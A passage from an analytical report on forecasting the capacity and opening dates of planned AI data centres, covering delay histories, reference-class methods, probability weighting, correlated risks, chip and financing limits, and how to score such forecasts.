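| Doña Ana | Operations in late 2026 | First half of 2027 (Oracle); 2029 (Knuhtsen and colleagues) | Air permit, gas pipeline | Buildings nearly complete in October 2026, without power |
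| New Jersey | 100 MW by the end of 2025 | First 25 MW moved from July to August 2025 | Late equipment, slow installation | 25 MW in mid-December 2025; 50 MW by early 2026 |
| Denton and other CoreWeave sites | First deliveries by mid-2025 | 250 MW by the end of 2025 | Permits, redesign, weather | Year-end target missed |
| First Colossus | 100,000 H100s by autumn 2025 | None | – | Launched in August 2024 |
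| Aurora | 180 petaflops in 2018 | One exaflop in 2021 | Intel's chips | 1.012 exaflops in May 2024; generally open in January 2025 |
| Edinburgh | Exascale, installation from 2025 | Cancelled in August 2024 | Government funding | Revived in June 2025 with up to £750 million |

### What separates the cases

The developer's experience seems to matter most for the construction itself. DataOne and Core Scientific ran into late equipment, bad weather and slow installation, which an experienced builder would have allowed for. Cloudburst, another newcomer, also set an over-optimistic first date. But Oracle and STACK didn't get a pipeline across state land despite their experience, and Intel failed to deliver Aurora's chips after decades of designing chips. Crusoe, though also a fairly new developer, put up its first two buildings at Abilene in record time.

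Power supply separates the cases more clearly, though projects that generate power on site also differ from one another. Texas approved a 360 MW gas plant for Abilene six days after Crusoe applied, while New Mexico has spent more than a year on Project Jupiter without issuing a permit. A developer that generates power on site has to wait for the environmental regulator and the pipeline company instead of the utility, which saves time only where they are quicker.

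Construction of Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana began at around the same time as Abilene's. The campus uses grid power, and Cleanview finds that it passed a gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. On-site power can also be expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with a typical $9 to $11 billion for an empty building with a power supply.

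In these histories, having a tenant, or the prospect of finding another, appears to affect whether a project survives. Crusoe found a new customer for the land beside Abilene within weeks of OpenAI's withdrawal. The Edinburgh machine had a single source of money, and the project stopped when that funding ended. The histories provide little evidence on whether a committed tenant speeds up a project, because nearly all the late projects had one.

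One problem delays less of a project when a small first phase can open without the rest. DataOne could open 25 MW while it waited for the chillers for the next 25 MW. Shackelford's first gas permit would have been enough for three buildings even if the second had never been granted. Project Jupiter's four large buildings depend on the same permit and the same pipeline, so they'll probably be late together. A forecaster looking at a new gigawatt plan should ask how much of it could run without the largest outstanding approval.

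### Which sites get written about

These projects can't be used to estimate a delay rate, since they are so well documented partly because they went badly or remarkably well. Knuhtsen and colleagues chose New Jersey, Denton and Doña Ana as examples of delays their firm had caught early, in an article promoting the firm's forecasts. Colossus became famous because it broke records. Epoch AI covers 99 sites, and most of them get far less press coverage than Project Jupiter, which is in the news daily.

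Suppose developers announce 100 projects and 30 run late. If journalists write histories of 20 late projects and five on-time ones, 80% of the histories are about delays. If 60 projects had run late and journalists had written up the same numbers of each, the share would still be 80%, so reading more of the histories wouldn't show how many of the 100 ran late.

Selective coverage also weakens comparisons between developers. A new developer that opened a 40 MW site on time would be evidence against the importance of experience, but it is unlikely to be written about. Public supercomputers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Frontier, built at Oak Ridge in Tennessee for the same department as Aurora, was due in 2021 and passed an exaflop in May 2022, two years before Aurora did. Frontier is rarely mentioned in discussions of late computers, but any estimate of how late public supercomputers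 are should include it.

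## Turning a list of plans into a forecast

Without a measured delivery rate, a forecaster still has to decide how much each plan should count. The options range from ignoring every plan to giving each one its own probability and range of dates.

### Ways to weight a plan

The simplest option is to ignore plans. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculated its growth rates from 57 leading systems that were already running, so announcements could not distort them. This works well for measuring the past, but a forecast for next year made this way leaves out unfinished buildings that already have roofs and cooling equipment.

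Another option is to count a plan in full if it passes a test and otherwise leave it out. SemiAnalysis does roughly this, requiring two or three out of land, power and permits. Knuhtsen and colleagues accept a signed purchase agreement, a long ground lease or ownership through a shell company as evidence of land, and a grid connection or the purchase of on-site generation as evidence of power. Permits include air permits for sites that generate their own electricity. Epoch's database is stricter, since it requires construction to have started.

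A threshold is quick to apply and removes most speculative campuses, but it treats a project that barely passes as certain. Core Scientific's Denton campus had land, power and a tenant, and still missed its date. Borderline cases also depend on interpretation. Project Jupiter has land, nearly finished buildings and a choice of fuel cells, but no permit for the power plant, so whether it passes depends on what the forecaster accepts as a source of power.

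Giving each project a probability avoids an all-or-nothing decision. For a given deadline, the calculation is:

Chance of opening in time = chance that the project is ever built × chance that it opens by the deadline if it is built

If a site has an 80% chance of being built, and a 75% chance of being ready in time if it is, its chance of being ready in time is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, or 60%. The two chances are best estimated separately because they depend on different evidence. A tenant and permits mostly affect whether a project gets built, while roofs and chillers mostly show when it will open. No tracker covered here publishes success rates for each stage of development, so these probabilities are largely judgements.

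A forecaster can also shift the announced dates, as ERCOT did when it added 180 days to every large load. A uniform shift can be badly wrong even if it equals the average delay. Suppose half of all projects open on time and half open a year late, so the average delay is six months. A site due three months before the deadline and a site due seven months before it each have a 50% chance of meeting it, but adding six months to both dates makes the first look certain to miss the deadline and the second look certain to meet it. Using the whole range of past delays avoids this error.

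### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting takes that range from similar projects that have finished. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people planning a project focus on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Kahneman gave the example of a team that expected to write a school textbook in about two years but took eight. After the team made its estimate, one member recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

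Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned this idea into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of comparable past projects, records how each outcome differed from its plan, and uses the distribution of those differences as the starting forecast for the new project. Details of the new project can then justify an adjustment. The class has to include projects that failed, or the forecast will overstate the chance of success.

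Large projects in other industries often finish late. *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) found that eight in ten of the 245 dams it studied finished late, and that the dams took 44% longer than planned on average. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 IT projects. One in six had an extreme cost overrun, and that group ran almost 70% over schedule on average. A forecast based only on the typical project would miss these long delays.

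The average schedule overrun for dams would be a poor basis for forecasting a campus, because a campus can open one building at a time, while a dam is useless until it is nearly finished. Applying that average to a 24-month campus plan would give 35 months. Percentage overruns also depend on how ambitious the original plan was. DataOne's first New Jersey building overran its four-month plan by at least 150% and was still fast for the industry.

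Even the closest reference classes for AI clusters are imperfect. Sightline found that 26 to 36% of the data centres due in 2025 were late, but most of them were much smaller than a gigawatt. Four of Epoch's five gigawatt-scale campuses missed their forecast dates by at least three months, but five projects are too few to give a reliable rate. A forecaster could reasonably start with even odds that a gigawatt phase will open more than three months late, then adjust for its power supply and visible progress.

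Knuhtsen and colleagues recommend examining each filing instead of relying on a general percentage. The two approaches work together, because the filings help determine which reference class a project belongs in. A campus that has permits and has ordered transformers should be in a different class from one that has only been announced in a press release.

### A worked example

In this invented example, four sites are all due by the same date. Each opens in full or not at all.

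| Announced size | Chance of ever being built | Chance of being on time if built | Chance of opening by the date | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 GW |
| 1.5 GW | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 GW |
| 2 GW | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 GW |
| 5 GW | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.15 GW |
| **Total: 9.5 GW** | | | | **2.45 GW** |

A site's expected capacity is its size multiplied by its chance of opening. The 5 GW campus makes up more than half of the announced capacity but only 6% of the expected capacity.

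Forecasting the largest site to open takes another calculation, which works down the list from the biggest plan. The 5 GW site has a 0.03 chance of opening. The 2 GW site is the largest if it opens and the 5 GW site doesn't. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of that is 0.97 × 0.25 = 0.24. The same method gives a 0.44 chance that the largest is 1.5 GW, a 0.26 chance that it is 1 GW and a 0.03 chance that nothing opens.

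The largest site therefore has a median size of 1.5 GW, a mean of about 1.55 GW, and a 0.27 chance of reaching at least 2 GW. The median is safer to report because a small change in the chance of a very large campus can move the mean a lot. Raising the 5 GW site's chance from 0.03 to 0.10 increases the mean to 1.8 GW but leaves the median unchanged.

The other weighting methods give quite different forecasts from the same list. The threshold in this table admits only the two smaller sites.

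| Method | Total capacity | Chance that a site of at least 2 GW opens |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every announcement | 9.5 GW | 1 |
| Exclude every plan | 0 | 0 |
| Apply a threshold | 2.5 GW | 0 |
| Give every site the same 26% chance | 2.45 GW | 0.45 |
| Give each site its own chance | 2.45 GW | 0.27 |

The threshold and probability forecasts give nearly the same total capacity, but the threshold forecast rules out a site of 2 GW or more. The flat discount gives the right total only because it was chosen to do so. It gives the 5 GW site a 26% chance of opening instead of 3%, and implies a 30% chance that none of the four sites will open. A discount based on a whole list is therefore a poor way to forecast the largest cluster.

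### When sites fail together

The calculation above assumes that delays at different sites are independent. A transformer shortage, a late generation of chips or a pause on grid connections would make that assumption false. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, one with plentiful equipment and one with a shortage.

| Site | Chance with plentiful equipment | Chance with a shortage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
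| 1 GW | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 GW | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 2 GW | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 5 GW | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 |

Expected capacity is still 2.45 GW, because each site's average chance is the same as before. But the chance that nothing opens rises from 0.03 to 0.05, and the chance of getting at least 4.5 GW rises from 0.16 to 0.20. The forecast for the largest site hardly changes, with the median still 1.5 GW and the chance of reaching 2 GW still 0.27.

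Shared causes matter far more in a long list of smaller sites. If 50 sites of 200 MW each have an even chance of opening, the expected total is 5 GW. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is 0.7 GW. If each site's chance is instead 0.7 under good conditions and 0.3 under equally likely bad ones, the standard deviation is 2.1 GW. A forecaster who ignored shared causes would report a range about a third as wide as it should be.

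In a forecast of total capacity, the supply of transformers, turbines and chips therefore deserves more attention than any one campus. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that these supply chains had all tightened over the previous year, according to Rigzone's *Data Center Electricity Use Surges*. The IEA also used satellite tracking and found that many on-site gas projects were still at an early stage.

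### Phases and unlisted sites

The example should also allow for partial delivery. Suppose the 2 GW site has four phases of 500 MW, and the chances that at least one, two, three and all four will open by the date are 0.7, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25. Its expected capacity is 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.25) = 0.9 GW, up from 0.5 GW, even though the chance of finishing the whole campus hasn't changed. The expected total for all four sites rises from 2.45 to 2.85 GW. The expected size of the largest site rises slightly, from 1.55 to 1.58 GW, because a partly finished 2 GW campus is rarely the largest of the four.

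Forecasters should never treat the phases of one campus as independent. If the phases open in order, a later phase can't be more likely than an earlier one to be open by a given date. If the whole campus depends on one pipeline, every phase may have almost the same chance of being open by that date.

The forecast should also allow for sites that nobody has announced or found. Epoch AI thinks its data include most record-holding sites from 2024 to 2028 but probably miss at least one past record holder. The data cover the United States best, so the missing site may well be in another country. In the example, adding a 5% chance of an unlisted 2 GW site raises the chance that the largest site reaches 2 GW from 27% to 31%.

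The allowance for unannounced sites should shrink as the deadline approaches. A gigawatt site takes at least a year to build, and the construction is visible, so few could appear unnoticed within the next six months. For a date four years away, the site that will be largest may not have been announced yet.

Unlisted sites matter more for total capacity. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the IEA is using satellites to track 93 large AI sites. Their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach 50 GW when complete. The IEA expects the world to add 120 GW of data centres by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. Even if the remaining 33 GW at the tracked sites all opened by then, it would supply little more than a third of that 90 GW of AI capacity. The rest would have to come from smaller sites and from campuses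 where construction hasn't visibly begun.

### Comparing the forecast with past growth

Analysts can compare a forecast built from individual sites with one that extrapolates from past growth. If the two differ greatly, either the list is missing something or growth is about to change.

Extrapolations from early 2025 have been too low so far. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extended its growth rates year by year, starting from Colossus, the largest system in March 2025. The table compares its projections with Epoch's estimates for Colossus 2, which had the most computing capacity from mid-June 2026.

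| Measure | Extrapolation for June 2026 | Colossus 2 in mid-2026 | Extrapolation for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1.1 million | 20 million |
| Power | 600 MW | 946 MW of IT power | 9 GW |
| Cost | $14 billion for hardware | $35.8 billion including buildings | $200 billion for hardware |

(The extrapolation measures H100-equivalents with 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit, but this makes little difference for a site full of Nvidia chips.)

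By June 2026, Colossus 2 was roughly as large as the paper's extrapolation for June 2027. The gap is partly due to the paper's growth rates including government machines, which grew more slowly, but even the industry-only rate of 2.7 times a year would have given only about 700,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026. The comparison is also slightly unfair because the paper's forecast was for single systems, and a data centre may contain several.

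RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) made a similar forecast, based on the growth in training runs, that training could need up to 1 GW at one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. New Carlisle passed 1 GW of facility power in about March 2026, though its owner may not use the whole campus for one training run. The 8 GW is close to the 9 GW in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, but Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim worked on both papers, so the two forecasts aren't independent. A later forecast by Epoch and the power research institute EPRI was lower, at more than 4 GW for a leading training run by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*.

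Epoch's 2026 trends are much steeper, with computing capacity doubling every seven months (a 3.3-fold increase each year) and power every ten. If both trends continued from Colossus 2 to June 2030, a site would have about 26 GW of IT power and almost 130 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times the power and more than six times the computing capacity in the earlier extrapolation. Epoch itself extends the computing trend only to April 2028.

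### How much the trends depend on plans

Epoch AI fitted the seven-month doubling time only to past records, so planned sites don't affect it. It counts ten of these records, but its table shows nine. It also ran 1,000 simulations, randomly varying the sizes and dates within their likely errors. The middle 90% of growth rates ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, equivalent to doubling times of ten and five months.

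The ten-month figure for power doesn't seem to depend on plans either. Epoch AI's power series has six observed records, from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026. A line fitted to those six gives a doubling time of 10.1 months. Adding the five later records, which were projections when Epoch compiled the series, lengthens the doubling time to about 14 months.

The planned sites are well below the power trend. The trend implies about 4.6 GW of IT power at the largest site in May 2028, while the largest campus on Epoch's list for that month, Fairwater Wisconsin, is planned to have 2.3 GW. The gap in computing capacity is smaller because newer chips do more computation per watt. For January 2028, the trend implies roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, while the largest campus on the list, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, is planned to have 3.7 million.

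Epoch expects computing capacity to return to its trend in late 2027 or early 2028. This forecast, unlike the trend itself, depends entirely on unfinished sites, mainly Hyperion and a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Epoch reviewed every known site that might take the record and concluded that growth is unlikely to exceed the trend through 2028.

The historical records are uncertain too. Epoch expects 80% of its size estimates for record sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, and 80% of the dates to be within three months. Choosing the largest of many uncertain estimates tends to select one that is too high. For example, Prometheus held the record in June 2026 until Epoch cut its estimate of the site's size by almost half. Epoch also says that delays are the more likely error, so a forecaster who simulates the sizes and dates of planned sites before picking the largest should make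 late openings more likely than early ones.

### Limits from chips and money

Chip supply provides another check on total capacity. Epoch AI estimates the facility power that chips need by multiplying the power of the chips alone by 2.5. The server, IT and cooling overheads for GB200 systems at an ordinary site give a similar multiplier, 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44.

Suppose a list of plans implies 30 GW of new facility power in one year. Dividing by 2.5 leaves 12 GW for the chips, enough for 10 million chips that draw 1.2 kW each, or 25 million H100-equivalents. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres, doubling roughly every nine months, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. They probably mean H100-equivalents, since Epoch counted 20.2 million of those sold by the end of 2025. At that rate the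 world would add about 30 million in the following year, just enough for the 30 GW. A list that implied 60 GW would need 50 million, so it would fail the test even if its developers had all their permits.

Chip supply is a looser limit on a single site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that the world could make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030. A site with 2 million chips would need between 1% and 27% of that year's production. Even at the low estimate, there would be enough chips for the site, but its owner would have to outbid almost everyone else. The paper predicted that power would be the main constraint and suggested that companies would respond by spreading training runs across several campuses. If they do, the size of the largest cluster will become a worse guide to the size of the largest training run.

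Money sets a tighter limit on the steepest trend. At Epoch's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a 26 GW site would cost about $1 trillion. Rigzone reports that the IEA puts the combined capital spending of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by 75% in 2026. A single site would cost more than the five companies' combined expected capital spending for 2026, so the power trend will probably slow well before June 2030.

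Financing is a weaker reason to doubt plans for the next year or two. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would force them to use savings, borrow or find outside investors. But in an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

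An earlier Epoch AI essay argued that growth would slow because larger projects take longer to plan and build. A company can rent chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about six months, but a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors also prefer to see what each step earns before paying for the next. The essay estimated that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year of waiting, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

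The main objection is that investors may not wait, since they can judge a new model from early results. Developers can also apply for permits before they have funding. The essay cited Hyperion as a slow project that would open in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch now expects it to open in early 2028. The essay acknowledged that the added wait could be as short as four months. Its argument is mainly about the total computing a company owns, so it applies only loosely to a single site.

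### Scoring the forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a copy saved before anyone knew the outcome. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) links to a public data file, and a forecaster could save a dated copy every month. Each copy should keep the original promise even after the developer revises it. For every phase, the forecaster should also record the size, the measure of power, the deadline and the probability of meeting it.

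The forecaster should decide in advance what evidence will settle each forecast, because estimates of finished sites change too. In August 2026, an Epoch AI entry listed Colossus 2 at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, 21% below Epoch's forecast for the year, but the figure in the 30 November ranking was 5% above the forecast. Epoch's estimate of the site's IT power was 946 MW both in August and on 6 November, so much of the increase may come from a new estimate of its chips. A rule such as using the copy from 31 March of the following year would prevent a forecaster from choosing whichever estimate makes the forecast look more accurate.

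The Brier score is a simple measure for yes-or-no forecasts. For each site, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the site opened in time and 0 means that it didn't. It squares those differences and averages them, so lower is better. If the 1 GW and 1.5 GW sites open and the other two don't, the four separate probabilities score:

(0.1² + 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.03²) ÷ 4 = 0.058

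Accepting every announcement scores 0.5. The threshold scores a perfect 0 because it happened to admit exactly the sites that opened, but one good year is weak evidence that a threshold works. If the probabilities in the example are correct, the threshold would average 0.195 over many repetitions, compared with 0.137 for the separate probabilities, 0.28 for a flat 26%, 0.45 for excluding every plan and 0.56 for accepting every plan.

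Forecasts of size need a range as well as a median. If a forecaster gives 80% ranges, about four in five should contain the true value. It could take several years to show whether the ranges are too narrow, because sites due in the same year share causes of delay, so 40 of them provide much less evidence than 40 independent cases.

Forecasts for mid-2027 allow an early comparison of lists with trends. In June 2026 Epoch expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and its August entry projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. Epoch's trend gives about 2.9 million for 1 July 2027, with a 90% range of roughly 2.1 to 4.0 million, so the list's August figure was below the range. Epoch's higher November estimate for the site may have narrowed the gap, so the comparison should use both forecasts as they stood on the same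 day.
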